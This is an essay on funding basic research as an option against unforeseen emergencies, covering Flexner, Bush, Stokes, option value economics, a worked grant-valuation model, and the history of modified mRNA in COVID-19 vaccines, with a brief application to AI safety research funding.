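# Basic research as an option against unforeseen emergencies, and whether AI safety research can be funded that way

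## The argument for funding research before its use is known

Basic research is work to find out how some part of the world behaves, whether or not anyone has a use for the answer yet. Governments, universities and foundations fund it for several reasons, including economic growth, curiosity and preparedness. The argument from preparedness is that emergencies come without notice and research often takes decades to yield anything practical, so a society that starts looking for knowledge only when it needs it will probably be too late. It should therefore build up a stock of knowledge to draw on when something goes wrong. The usual example since 2020 is the COVID-19 vaccines, which companies developed in months from much older science. The argument also bears on research into the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), which people are funding now to guard against failures that may take an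 unforeseen form or may never happen.

The COVID-19 pandemic led several writers to argue for funding research before its use is known. Mills and Mills (2021), in *COVID-19 Vaccines*, traced the vaccines to a meeting of molecular biologists in Cambridge in April 1960, and concluded that a government hoping for similar successes in future crises should pay for discovery now. *The Auspicious History — and Future — of Basic Science Research*, an R Street Institute essay that predates the vaccines, argued that policymakers are wrong to suppose that a government can simply order the knowledge a problem requires. It predicted that a vaccine would come from existing molecular biology and genomics, and one did. Partha Majumder, a former president of the Indian Academy of Sciences, made a similar argument in Frontline after the 2023 Nobel Prize for work on messenger RNA (mRNA, the molecule that carries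 genetic instructions inside a cell). He wrote that basic science had given humanity an "option" against COVID-19, and that continued investment in it was the best "insurance policy".

### Flexner and Bush

Most of this reasoning goes back to two American texts. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Flexner (1939) argued that nobody can tell in advance which research will prove useful. Abraham Flexner then ran the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where scholars had no duties and chose their own subjects. He recalled asking the industrialist George Eastman to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman named the radio pioneer Marconi, and Flexner replied that Marconi's share had been practically negligible. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetism in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz had detected the waves in 1887 and 1888, neither with any practical use in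 mind. Flexner also cited Paul Ehrlich, who as a first-semester anatomy student ignored dissection and stained things different colours at his desk. Ehrlich's stains later let doctors tell bacteria apart and examine blood.

These are good examples, but Flexner picked them because they had worked out. He doesn't count the research that led nowhere, though he concedes that there was a lot of it and that the waste "looks prodigious". He replies that the gains from bacteriology alone far exceeded whatever was wasted in developing it. He also doesn't rest his case on usefulness. He thought learning justified itself and would have funded the mathematicians anyway, though he hoped the Institute's work would prove useful someday. His essay therefore supports the case for preparedness less than its title suggests. It contributes the point that the uses of research are unpredictable.

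The Second World War linked the case for basic research to emergencies. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organised American wartime research. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him what lessons from that work could be applied in peacetime. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) answered that the government should pay for basic research in universities and let them choose their subjects and methods. He wrote that wartime advances in military medicine had been possible only because of "a large backlog of scientific data" from before the war. His medical advisers went further and argued that the war had mainly sped up the use of facts already known in civilian medicine.

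Bush called this stock "scientific capital". He argued for adding to it on the grounds that nobody can predict what a particular investigation will yield, but some fraction of many investigations is certain to produce something highly useful. That is a reason to fund many investigations and wait for results, and Bush wanted funding commitments of five years or longer. His argument doesn't establish how large the fraction is, or the lag between a research result and its first practical use. It would hold even if only one investigation in ten thousand produced something useful, sixty years later, which would be little help in an emergency.

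Bush also wanted the stock to include people. His plan provided 24,000 undergraduate scholarships and 900 graduate fellowships in science, at a cost of about $30 million a year. All recipients would join a National Science Reserve, which the government could call on in a war or another declared emergency. Bush thought the money would be well spent even if preparedness were the only benefit, which is about as close as he comes to using the modern language of options.

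Bush argued that the government should pay for basic research because industry would not, since such research has little commercial value to whoever does it. He also did not trust it to agencies that had operations to run. A committee under Isaiah Bowman, the president of Johns Hopkins University, described a "perverse law" by which applied research drives out pure research whenever there is pressure for quick results.

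Bush's opponents included Senator Harley Kilgore, who, as the R Street Institute's essay recounts, wanted a science foundation that would steer research towards socially desirable ends. In *Completing the Bush Model*, the political scientist Donald Stokes later interpreted Bush's doctrine partly as a move in that dispute. Scientists wanted the wartime funding to continue without the wartime control, and the theory that research does best when left alone suited them well. Their interest in the theory doesn't refute it, but it is a reason to want evidence beyond grant recipients' testimony.

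### Which research the argument is about

Bush wrote that scientists do basic research "without thought of practical ends". Stokes thought this described much basic science poorly. Louis Pasteur, for example, wanted to understand microbes at the most fundamental level because wine was spoiling and anthrax was killing sheep. Pasteur belongs at both ends of a line that runs from basic to applied, so Stokes replaced the line with a grid that classifies research by whether the researchers seek fundamental understanding and whether they consider its use.

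| | Does not consider use | Considers use |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr on the structure of the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur on microbes) |
| **Does not seek understanding** | No name, though Stokes notes that the cell is not empty | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison on electric lighting) |

Technology can lead to basic research as well as follow from it. Irving Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for the physics of surfaces after becoming fascinated by electronic components that General Electric was already manufacturing. But focusing too narrowly on use can mean missing a discovery. One night Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, saw something odd, wrote it in his notebook and carried on with the lighting business. Stokes suggests that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to ask what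 it meant.

Stokes sorts research by the researcher's aim. A funder also has to decide who picks the topic, so the terms here cover both. In *undirected research*, the researchers choose the topic for its scientific interest, and the funder requires no particular use. *Use-inspired research* seeks basic understanding but is chosen with a practical use in mind. In *directed research*, the funder sets the topic or goal in advance to solve a stated problem. The last two can overlap. For example, a health agency that orders a basic study of how a parasite escapes the immune system is funding research that is both.

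These labels matter to the argument, and they are easy to apply inconsistently. Majumder counts the prizewinning mRNA work of Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman as basic science, while Mills and Mills describe Karikó in the 1990s as exploring medical uses for mRNA. Both descriptions can be true, because work in Pasteur's cell seeks both understanding and use. But if most of the research used in emergencies comes from that cell, the record supports funding basic research with broad uses in view much more than it supports funding whatever interests a scientist.

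### Emergencies and options

*The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat 2021) defines a crisis as "an immediate, extreme threat to human life, prosperity, or freedom", and this report uses "emergency" in the same sense. In an emergency, an answer from research is worth a great deal, and delay is harmful because losses mount or the threat becomes harder to contain. According to Gross and Sampat, OSRD's leaders understood that the time for basic research is before a crisis, and that during one they had to apply what they already knew. Gross (2021) lists this reliance on existing knowledge among the similarities between the wartime effort and the response to COVID-19.

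The preparedness argument relies on emergencies being surprising, although the definition of an emergency doesn't require it. A funder can foresee a kind of emergency without knowing its details, such as a pandemic whose virus and year are unknown. The more a funder can foresee about an emergency, the stronger the case for commissioning research on it directly.

The word "option" comes from finance, where it means the right, but not the obligation, to do something later on terms fixed now. Suppose a woman is waiting to hear about a job in a town with no bus. For $200, a dealer agrees to hold a used car for her at $8,000 until the end of the month. If she gets the job, she buys the car; otherwise, she has spent $200 but avoided spending $8,000 on a car she doesn't need. Either way, the $200 bought her the ability to accept the job if it was offered. The value of such an ability is called *option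 value*, and it exists whether or not the occasion to use it ever arises.

In the research version, the $200 is what a funder spends now on salaries, equipment and training, and the job offer is the emergency. The $8,000 is the cost of *exercising the option*, that is, of turning existing knowledge into a working response once the emergency has begun. It can be by far the larger sum. Gross and Sampat point out that somebody has to manufacture an invention, distribute it and get people to use it before it can end a crisis, and a government may have to build the factories before it knows whether the product works. Majumder's two words differ in meaning here, because an insurance policy pays out when the house burns down, whereas a stock of knowledge doesn't help in an emergency until someone spends a good deal more.

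An option's expiry date is harder to match to something in research. A published result doesn't expire, but the people who know how to work with it retire or change subject, and training replacements is slow. In 1945 Bush wrote, "We have been living on our fat." He put the wartime loss at about 150,000 bachelor's degrees in science and technology, and expected a shortfall of about 17,000 advanced degrees by 1955. Majumder adds that nobody notices the decline at first, because applied scientists can go on using old discoveries for years. The emergency also sets a deadline, since an answer that arrives after the worst is over has lost most of its value.

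Funding research differs from reserving the car in two ways. First, the buyer knows which car she has reserved and what it will cost, while a research funder does not know which emergency the work might help with or what it will cost to use. Second, nobody else can take the reserved car, but anyone can use a published result, so every potential funder has some reason to let another one pay.

### Four claims the argument needs

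That some piece of old research helped in an emergency is easy enough to establish. To get from there to a policy of funding research with no use in view, the argument needs four claims to hold together:

1. The researchers were not aiming at the emergency.
2. Without the funding, the knowledge would not have existed in time.
3. The same money, spent on directed work, would have done less.
4. When the emergency came, people could put the knowledge to use.

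Advocates mostly offer evidence about the researchers' aims, because that is the part of their case an anecdote can show. But how far those aims were from the eventual use varies. A scientist who studied one virus was not aiming at the next one, but was closer to the eventual use than Maxwell was.

A story is much worse at showing the counterfactual, what would have happened had nobody funded the research. Flexner called Marconi "inevitable" because, given Maxwell and Hertz, somebody was going to build a radio, but he doesn't explain why Hertz was any less inevitable given Maxwell. Bush mentions many wartime cases of separate groups discovering the same thing, and he expected foreign scientists to eventually rediscover whatever the Americans kept secret. At the Cambridge meeting of 1960, French and British groups also found that they had been studying the same molecule. If discovery often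 works like this, withdrawing a grant usually delays a result, and the delay does harm only if an emergency occurs during it. Avoiding such delays could still be worth a lot across many grants and many possible emergencies, but this is a more modest claim than advocates usually make.

The comparison with directed research gets the least attention and may well matter most. Penicillin, an example Bush uses more than once, can support either approach. Alexander Fleming noticed the mould by accident during studies unrelated to drugs, yet Bush credits government coordination with getting the drug to the troops in time. Bush saw no conflict, because he wanted freedom for discovery and coordination for development. But a funder with a fixed budget still has to divide it, and neither Bush nor Flexner compares the return on a dollar spent on each. Gross and Sampat end on what they consider the most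 important open question, whether any reliable method exists for choosing which fields to fund in ordinary times against emergencies that nobody can predict. A funder with such a method should direct the money, but otherwise it looks more sensible to spread it across many fields and let researchers choose.

People's ability to use knowledge when they need it depends partly on things that research grants don't buy. OSRD had offices for small production runs and field tests, and close ties to the soldiers who would use the equipment. Gross and Sampat also leave open how easily researchers and organisations can switch to a crisis problem at short notice. If they can't switch easily, some of the money for research would do more good if spent on standing teams and spare factory capacity.

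AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and to detect or limit harm when they don't. Some of it is close to Edison's cell, such as testing a particular model for dangerous behaviour before its release. Some is closer to Pasteur's, such as working out how a neural network (the kind of program behind most current AI) arrives at its outputs. The question of preparedness arises because a bad enough failure of an AI system would be an emergency in Gross and Sampat's sense, nobody can say beforehand which system will fail or how, and research that begins only after the failure may finish too late. Safety research differs from Bush's basic research in one respect, because by definition it has a practical use in mind. A funder who wants something like Bush's stock therefore has to decide how far from present systems and known failures to let researchers go.

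## What option theory says such research is worth

Bush claimed that industry would neglect basic research, and around 1960 economists developed that claim into a theory. Over the next thirty-odd years, other economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open, mostly with parks, dams and factories in mind. A funder who combines the two lines of work can list fairly exactly which quantities determine whether a grant is worth its cost, though most of them are hard to estimate.

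### Why companies pay for too little research

Richard Nelson, who studied the economics of research at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* in 1959. He started from the gap between what research is worth to society and what it is worth to the firm that pays for it. A firm that develops a better paint can sell it, but if the firm discovers how pigments absorb light, the people best placed to use the discovery may be makers of solar cells. Nelson expected firms with many different products to do more basic research than specialised ones, because a surprising result is more likely to fit one of their businesses. But he expected even these firms to do less than society would want, especially if the returns were slow.

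Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, traced the problem to the nature of information. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so it spreads most widely when it is free, but then its producers earn nothing from it. It is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its value until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Research is risky too, and nobody will insure researchers against failure, because insured researchers would have less reason to succeed.

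These problems are worst for basic research, because its output is used in further research. Arrow gave the example of someone who discovers that a metal resists high heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge firms that use the metal for that purpose, but it would be much harder to charge another inventor who hears of the result and starts testing chemically related metals.

Arrow also described an imaginary economy without these difficulties about risk, where people trade "commodity-options", contracts that deliver a good only if a particular event happens. A farmer could sell one amount of wheat for delivery if the rain is good and another if it is bad. By extension, a laboratory could sell vaccine doses deliverable only in a pandemic, and their price would show how much preparing was worth. Real economies have only rough substitutes, such as insurance and company shares, so a funder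 has to estimate that value without a market price.

Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that don't depend on profits, should pay for research. He was less sure how much they should spend. He thought they could probably do no better than estimate future returns from past ones and adjust spending accordingly. This might work for crop breeding, but it is a poor guide to preparedness, because research against an emergency that has never happened shows no return until the emergency occurs.

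Arrow's advice on what to fund is more useful here. At the start of an inquiry nobody has much reason to prefer one approach to another, so he recommended funding a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as results come in. This relies on the funder getting some feedback along the way.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1964 Burton Weisbrod noticed that some of the people who value a service never buy it. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, retell his example of a privately owned park with giant sequoias. The owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay and still loses money. Closing the park could still be a mistake, because other people would pay something now to keep the possibility of visiting one day, including some who will never go. If their payments and the visitors' fees would together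 cover the costs, the park should stay open. The owner can't charge people who don't come, which is a reason for a public subsidy.

Weisbrod thought this kind of demand existed for every good but mattered only when people buy the good rarely and unpredictably, restarting production after a stop is very expensive, and nobody can store the good for later. Another economist, Long, replied in 1967 that option value matters only when the good has no adequate substitute. Reiling and Anderson kept all four conditions.

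Research against emergencies meets the first two conditions quite well, since nobody knows when the need will arise and a field that has lost its researchers takes years to rebuild. The condition that the good can't be stored holds for teams but not for papers, so Weisbrod's reasoning supports keeping skilled teams together more than producing any particular paper.

Reiling and Anderson also ask whether, if a natural area has option value, so does the output of the project that would destroy it. The same question applies to research budgets. Spare vaccine factories and directed research on likely viruses also make it possible to respond to an emergency that may never happen, so advocates can't count option value for undirected research without also counting it for these alternatives.

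They also shouldn't count option value twice. Long argued that it is a form of consumer's surplus, so anyone who has counted the benefits to future users has already counted it. Reiling and Anderson disagreed, at least where people don't know whether they will want the good, but they reported that nobody had yet measured option value in practice. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, adds that Weisbrod's kind of option value depends on people's aversion to risk and can be positive or negative.

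A second kind of option value comes from learning and doesn't depend on risk aversion. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, studied decisions that can't be undone. In Fisher's later, simpler version, a landowner decides in each of two periods whether to preserve or develop the land. Development is permanent, and by the second period the owner will know which use is worth more. Preserving the land in the first period therefore lets the owner choose the better use in the second, which developing it immediately would rule out.

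An owner who learns before choosing gets the average of the best outcomes, which Fisher writes as E[max], while an owner who must choose first gets only the best of the average outcomes, max[E]. By Jensen's inequality, E[max] is never smaller than max[E]. The difference between them is *quasi-option value*, the value of what the owner learns by putting off an irreversible decision.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. They treated the opportunity to build a factory as a *real option*, which is like a financial option but attached to a physical investment. Fisher sets out their basic model in symbols, and these invented numbers illustrate it. A factory costs $100 million and will earn $10 million this year. From next year it will earn either $15 million or $5 million a year for ever, with equal chances, and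 the interest rate is 10 per cent. If the firm builds today, the factory is worth $110 million on average, a profit of $10 million.

If the firm waits a year, it gives up this year's earnings but learns whether the factory is worth $165 million or only $55 million. It builds only in the first case, where it makes $65 million. That case has a 50% chance, so the expected profit from waiting, discounted by a year, is $29.5 million. This is $19.5 million more than the firm would expect to make by building today.

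Suppose uncertainty increases but the average stays the same, so that the factory will earn either $18 million or $2 million a year. Building today still yields $10 million on average. Waiting now yields $44.5 million, because the good outcome has improved and the bad one still costs the firm nothing. Greater uncertainty can therefore raise an option's value, but only if the holder learns the outcome before committing the money and is free to walk away. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, accordingly found that for an all-or-nothing decision, quasi-option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole.

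Quasi-option value is closely related to Dixit and Pindyck's option value, and Fisher argued that the two were the same. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is what learning is worth once the owner has decided to preserve, whereas Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of preserving, including the learning. In the first factory example, quasi-option value is about $20.5 million and Dixit and Pindyck's value is about $19.5 million. The difference is roughly what the firm loses by getting an average factory a year late.

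A grant is also an irreversible payment with an uncertain return, so a research funder may gain by waiting too, but only if, as with the firm, the news arrives in time to act on. A funder who waits to see which emergency is coming may not find out until it happens, with the whole lag still to run. So real option theory supports early research when the lag is long compared with the warning, and supports waiting when something useful, such as which of several fields is making progress, will become clear well before the emergency.

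### A worked example

Suppose a funder is considering a $2 million grant for undirected research. The expected benefit is the product of *m*, the chance that the research succeeds; *q*, the chance that a successful result is relevant to the emergency; *s*, the number of days by which a relevant result shortens the emergency; and *v*, the value of each day saved. If *m* is 0.1, *q* is 0.001, *s* is 30 and *v* is $15 billion, the expected benefit is $45 million. The value of *v* comes from *Lessons from the pandemic on the value of research infrastructure* (Roope, Candio and colleagues, 2021), and all the other inputs are invented.

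That would be the grant's value if the emergency came at once and the result were ready for it. To allow for timing, let *h* be the chance of the emergency in any year, *L* the lag in years, and *d* the discount factor, here 1/1.03, so that a dollar of benefit next year counts as about 97 cents now. The first emergency falls in year *t* with probability *h*(1 − *h*)^(*t* − 1), and a benefit in that year counts for *d*^*t*. The research helps only if *t* is greater than *L*. Adding up all the years after *L* gives the factor by which to multiply the $45 million:

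*F* = *h* *d* [*d*(1 − *h*)]^*L* / (1 − *d*(1 − *h*))

With a discount rate of 3 per cent, some rearranging gives a form that is easier to read:

*F* = [*h* / (*h* + 0.03)] × [(1 − *h*) / 1.03]^*L*

The first bracket is what *F* would be if the research were ready immediately. It is 0.40 if the yearly chance of the emergency is 2 per cent and 0.87 if the chance is 20 per cent. The second bracket lowers *F* for each year of lag, partly because the benefit comes later and partly because the emergency may come before the research is ready.

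| Yearly chance of emergency | Lag | *F* | Value if *q* is 1 in 1,000 | Value if *q* is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 years | 0.362 | $16.3 million | $1.6 million |
| 2% | 15 years | 0.190 | $8.5 million | $0.9 million |
| 20% | 2 years | 0.525 | $23.6 million | $2.4 million |
| 20% | 15 years | 0.020 | $0.9 million | $0.1 million |

If *q* is 1 in 1,000, the $2 million grant is worth making by a wide margin in three of the four cases. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, it is worth making in only one case, by a narrow margin.

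When the emergency is rare, the lag matters fairly little. Lengthening it from 2 years to 15 cuts the value by about half, because the chance of the emergency happening within those 15 years is only 26 per cent. If the yearly chance is 20 per cent, the same delay divides the value by about 27, because the emergency will almost certainly have happened by then. Forecasts of when AI might cause an emergency vary widely, so people who agree about everything else in the calculation can still disagree about what slow research is worth.

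That result depends on counting only the first emergency. If emergencies recurred and the research were equally useful in all of them, the longer lag would cut the value by about a third regardless of the yearly chance of an emergency, because a funder who missed the first would be ready for later ones. Counting only the first makes sense when it does irreparable damage, or when it prompts so much directed research that the older work adds little afterwards.

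The example's bigger weakness is *q*. Nobody can tell whether a piece of undirected research has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of being relevant to an unknown emergency, and in this example the case for the grant depends on which it is. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) wrote that he and Arrow had not properly understood the problem with putting tidy probabilities on research. He argued that in many real cases the people involved had not even imagined the path that events took, let alone given it a probability. The formula seems more useful for finding out which inputs a decision depends on than for producing dollar figures to rely on.

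Uncertainty about *q* doesn't raise the grant's value the way uncertainty about prices raised the value of waiting to build the factory. If *q* is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 500, its average is still 1 in 1,000 and the grant's value is still $45 million before adjusting for timing, because the funder has to pay before learning which it is. Paying in stages would help, since the funder could stop when a line of work looked hopeless, but only if that became clear before most of the money was spent.

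A funder can also try to choose work with a higher *q*. Nelson cited two surveys in which industrial research executives mostly named use-inspired fields as the most useful to them. If use-inspired research is ten times as likely to be relevant as undirected research, and otherwise the same, it is worth ten times as much. But usefulness to industry in ordinary times may be a poor guide to usefulness in an emergency, particularly an unforeseen one.

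With *m* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.001, a funder would have to make 10,000 such grants, at a total cost of $20 billion, to expect one relevant success. That is a programme for a large government or a group of them. The $15 billion a day, however, is a loss to the whole world. If a country has 3 per cent of world output and its government counts only national losses, the government would value even the best case in the table at about $0.7 million and turn the grant down. Nelson and Arrow described the same problem for firms.

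### The $15 billion day

Roope and colleagues started from the International Monetary Fund's estimate that COVID-19 would reduce world output by $11 trillion over 2020 and 2021. That is $458 billion a month, so they calculated that bringing an effective vaccine forward by one day could be worth up to $15 billion. They compared this with the budget of the Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, a partnership between the university and its hospitals that supported researchers working on the Oxford vaccine. The centre's total funding for 2017–2022 was about £114 million, less than 1 per cent of that amount.

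The authors say that the one-day saving is an assumption, and that estimating how much time the centre really saved would take detailed empirical work. On their figures, the centre would have repaid its whole budget by speeding up the vaccine by about a quarter of an hour. Almost any health research would pass that test, so it can't help anyone choose between programmes. The authors also list the centre among their affiliations, which is another reason to want the empirical work.

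Even a real day saved on one vaccine might be worth much less than $15 billion. That figure is an average loss over two years, and much of the loss would continue after a vaccine became available, while factories made doses and clinics gave them out. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines also worked. Roope and colleagues point out that the Oxford vaccine was much cheaper and easier to store, but they concede that a delay to it might have led to more work on the others, and they can't say how likely that was. The $15 billion, the only input in the worked example with a source, is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate. It also comes from an unusually expensive emergency, and a 20 per cent yearly chance of another as bad would be a very pessimistic assumption.

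The centre is in any case a doubtful example of undirected research, since its job is to turn laboratory science into treatments and England's health department ultimately pays for it. Roope and colleagues credit its usefulness to flexible funding. Researchers generally can't divert a grant for a specific study, but some of the centre's money could go to COVID-19 at short notice, which let groups run pilot studies while they applied for dedicated funds. This fits Dixit and Pindyck's idea of an option well, because whoever holds the money learns what the problem is before deciding how to spend it. It is a good argument for letting researchers change direction in an emergency, but it doesn't settle whether they should choose their topics for scientific interest beforehand.

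### When the option loses its value

The formula assumes that knowledge stays usable for ever once it is ready. Suppose instead that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that it becomes unusable, perhaps because the last people who can work with it retire. With a 2 per cent yearly chance of emergency and a lag of 2 years, the grant's value falls by half, from $16.3 million to $8.2 million. With a 20 per cent yearly chance of emergency, it falls by only about 15 per cent. The risk of losing usable knowledge therefore matters most when emergencies are rare, which is when a long lag matters least. A funder preparing for an emergency that may be fifty years off can accept slow research but has to worry about who will still understand it. Nelson observed that much of the science that new technology relies on is relatively old, which suggests that the yearly loss is often small.

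The example also leaves out the cost of exercising the option. This hardly matters for an emergency on the scale of COVID-19, because saving 30 days at $15 billion a day is worth $450 billion, and even if trials and factories cost $20 billion, that would be less than a twentieth of the benefit. In an emergency a hundred times smaller, the same $20 billion would exceed the $4.5 billion benefit, so nobody would pay it and the research would have no option value for that emergency.

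The cost can also be very small. Roope and colleagues describe a trial of dexamethasone run by researchers whom the Oxford centre supported. The drug was already cheap and widely available, but evidence that it worked against COVID-19 was missing. The trial found that it cut deaths by up to a third among hospital patients with severe breathing complications from the disease. According to the trial's chief investigator, treating eight patients saved one life and cost less than £50 in total. Similarly, national occupancy of English hospital beds suitable for ventilators never went above 62 per cent in the first wave of the pandemic, yet 30 per cent of hospitals filled up at some point. Roope and colleagues argue that live data on free beds would have let nearby hospitals relieve the full ones. If a country already has the drug or the bed, information about how to use it may be better value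 than more basic research.

Long's point about substitutes applies to rival routes to the same answer. The 30 days saved in the example should be measured against what would have happened without the grant. If there is a 90 per cent chance that another laboratory would have produced an equally good result in time, the grant is worth a tenth as much, and at 2 per cent a year with a two-year lag it no longer covers its $2 million cost. This also limits how far a funder can scale up the calculation, because the first of 10,000 grants to produce a usable vaccine may save 30 days, but a second success might save none.

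Funding several approaches to the same problem is worth much more when each is likely to fail. Gross and Sampat recount that during the Second World War nobody knew which method of separating uranium isotopes would work on a large scale, so OSRD paid for several until one did. They argue that in a crisis, spending too much on research usually does far less harm than spending too little. That is a sound reason to duplicate work on a known problem, but it is harder to apply before a crisis, when the funder doesn't know which problem to choose.

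Finally, research can make an emergency more likely by making people careless. Arrow noted that a fire insurance policy weakens the owner's motive to prevent fires, and people who believe that science will rescue them might take less care to avoid a pandemic. Research can also cause an emergency directly, if a dangerous organism escapes from a laboratory or someone uses a published method to do harm. Even a tiny increase in risk would cancel the benefit. If an $11 trillion emergency has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, research that permanently added about one in eight million to that chance would do as much expected harm as the $16.3 million of good in the table.

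Arrow and Fisher showed that uncertainty about the environmental damage from developing land can be a reason to restrict development. Publishing a dangerous result is like developing land because it can't be undone, whereas a funder who withholds the result can still release it later. Withholding it delays people who could have used it to prepare, and how much that matters again depends on how soon the emergency comes.

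## Case history: modified mRNA and the stabilised spike protein in COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines from Moderna and from Pfizer and BioNTech both deliver mRNA with instructions for making the spike, a large protein on the surface of the coronavirus. The recipient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. The mRNA in both vaccines differs from natural mRNA in two ways. An altered building block keeps it from causing severe inflammation, and a small edit to the instructions holds the spike in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. Different researchers developed the two changes, all with other diseases in mind.

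### Why injected RNA causes inflammation

After discovering mRNA, molecular biologists learned to make it in a test tube by supplying an enzyme with a DNA template and the four building blocks of RNA. The template determines which protein a cell will assemble from the mRNA, so in principle a doctor could use mRNA to make a patient's body produce almost any protein. According to *Could we have had mRNA vaccines earlier?*, a history from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Robert Malone of the Salk Institute proposed using mRNA as a drug in 1988. Two years later, Jon Wolff and several collaborators showed that it could produce proteins directly. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) dates the first test of an mRNA vaccine in mice to 1993.

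The main obstacle was the immune system. Cells are full of their own RNA, but RNA from outside often comes from a microbe or damaged tissue, and the body has sensors for it. A review, *The Pivotal Role of Chemical Modifications in mRNA Therapeutics*, describes the best-known ones, the Toll-like receptors (TLRs). Humans have ten, including four that detect DNA or RNA in the compartments where immune cells hold material they have just taken in. TLR3 responds to double-stranded RNA, and TLR7 and TLR8 respond mainly to single strands. Once triggered, these receptors make the cell release interferons and other alarm signals, which among other things switch on enzymes that destroy RNA. An mRNA drug therefore risks causing inflammation and being broken down before it has made much protein.

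TLR7 and TLR8 depend heavily on uridine, one of RNA's four building blocks, or *nucleosides*. *Cell surface RNAs define a new interface for immune recognition* explains that an enzyme first cuts the incoming RNA into fragments, and the sensors respond to a fragment only if free uridine also binds to them. Pseudouridine is a variant of uridine that human cells make. Gertrud Rey, in a virology blog post about the 2023 Nobel Prize, describes it as uridine with its base rotated, so that the base joins its sugar through a carbon atom instead of a nitrogen atom. The cell can still read it as uridine when building a protein. But replacing uridine with pseudouridine hinders the enzymes that cut up RNA and stops the RNA from binding to TLR7 and TLR8, according to another review, *RNA-triggered innate immunity*. Biologists worked out most of this mechanism after they knew that the replacement worked.

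### What the papers of 2005 and 2008 measured

Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, had spent years trying to make mRNA produce useful proteins. In 1997 she met Drew Weissman, an immunologist who had just arrived and wanted to develop an HIV vaccine. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, she recalled offering to make RNA for him, as she had for perhaps thirty other colleagues. He tested it on human immune cells and was delighted, because it produced a lot of protein and also a lot of inflammation, which can strengthen a vaccine. Karikó was worried, because she wanted to treat patients with mRNA without causing inflammation. She hadn't noticed the problem when she injected RNA into animals' brains, which she now attributes to animals being less sensitive than people.

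They tried to find out which kinds of RNA caused the trouble. Transfer RNA, which carries amino acids to where the cell assembles proteins, caused none. They knew that transfer RNA also has the most chemical modifications, and wondered whether the two facts were connected.

In *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors* (2005), Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues tested this in human cells. They first gave RNA from various natural sources to dendritic cells, which collect foreign material and present it to the rest of the immune system. Eight hours later they measured TNF-α, a protein that promotes inflammation. RNA from bacteria and from mitochondria (the parts of human cells that descend from bacteria) provoked the strongest response. Most mammalian RNA provoked only a weak response, and mammalian transfer RNA provoked no detectable response. Less modified RNA tended to cause more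 inflammation.

Natural RNAs differ in many ways besides modification, so the researchers then made their own RNA, replacing one or two of the four nucleosides with modified versions. They gave it to kidney cells they had engineered to carry particular human TLRs. Unmodified RNA triggered TLR3, TLR7 and TLR8. RNA with any of five modifications, including pseudouridine, did not trigger TLR7 or TLR8. Only two of the five also silenced TLR3, and pseudouridine had little or no effect on that receptor's response.

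Dendritic cells grown in culture also released less TNF-α and less IL-12, another alarm signal, when the RNA was modified. In dendritic cells taken directly from blood, only changes to uridine had this effect, which suggested that uridine mattered most. In a strand of 1,571 nucleosides, modifying just three to six reduced the response measurably, and modifying 14 to 29 cut it by about half.

All these measurements are of alarm signals from cells in a dish. Karikó and colleagues didn't inject any animals, test a vaccine or check whether modified mRNA produced more protein. They presented the work mainly as an explanation of how the immune system tells the body's RNA from a microbe's, and the university also emphasised telling "self from non-self" in its announcement (Penn Medicine, 2005). Therapeutic RNA appears at the end of the paper's last sentence, after autoimmune disease and viruses.

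According to Rey, Karikó and Weissman showed in 2008 that mRNA with pseudouridine was more stable and easier for cells to translate into protein. A later review, *Unique Features and Collateral Immune Effects of mRNA-LNP COVID-19 Vaccines*, reports that when they injected mice with mRNA for luciferase, an enzyme whose glow makes it easy to measure, the modified version had raised production in the spleen 78-fold a day later. In 2010 the researchers traced part of the improvement to another sensor, an enzyme that shuts down protein production when it detects foreign RNA. Pseudouridine activates this enzyme less. Adding a small chemical group to pseudouridine later produced N1-methyl-pseudouridine, which worked even better and is used in both COVID-19 vaccines.

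Not every laboratory got the same benefit from modifying mRNA. *mRNA as novel technology for passive immunotherapy*, a review of mRNA treatments, reports that the effects vary with the type of cell. It also cites a study of animals given mRNA in nanoparticles, in which pseudouridine neither reduced inflammation nor increased protein production. Whether modification helped was therefore still an open question for a company choosing unmodified mRNA in the 2010s.

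### Getting the mRNA into cells

Modified mRNA still needs something to protect it and carry it into cells. The 2005 experiments used lipofectin, a fatty laboratory reagent, whereas the vaccines use lipid nanoparticles, which are tiny particles of fat. Cholesterol and a polymer called polyethylene glycol help the particles fuse with cells and break down more slowly. Lalani and colleagues trace lipid nanoparticles to the discovery of liposomes in the 1960s, and credit the main advance to Pieter Cullis and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, who had substantial funding from the Canadian government.

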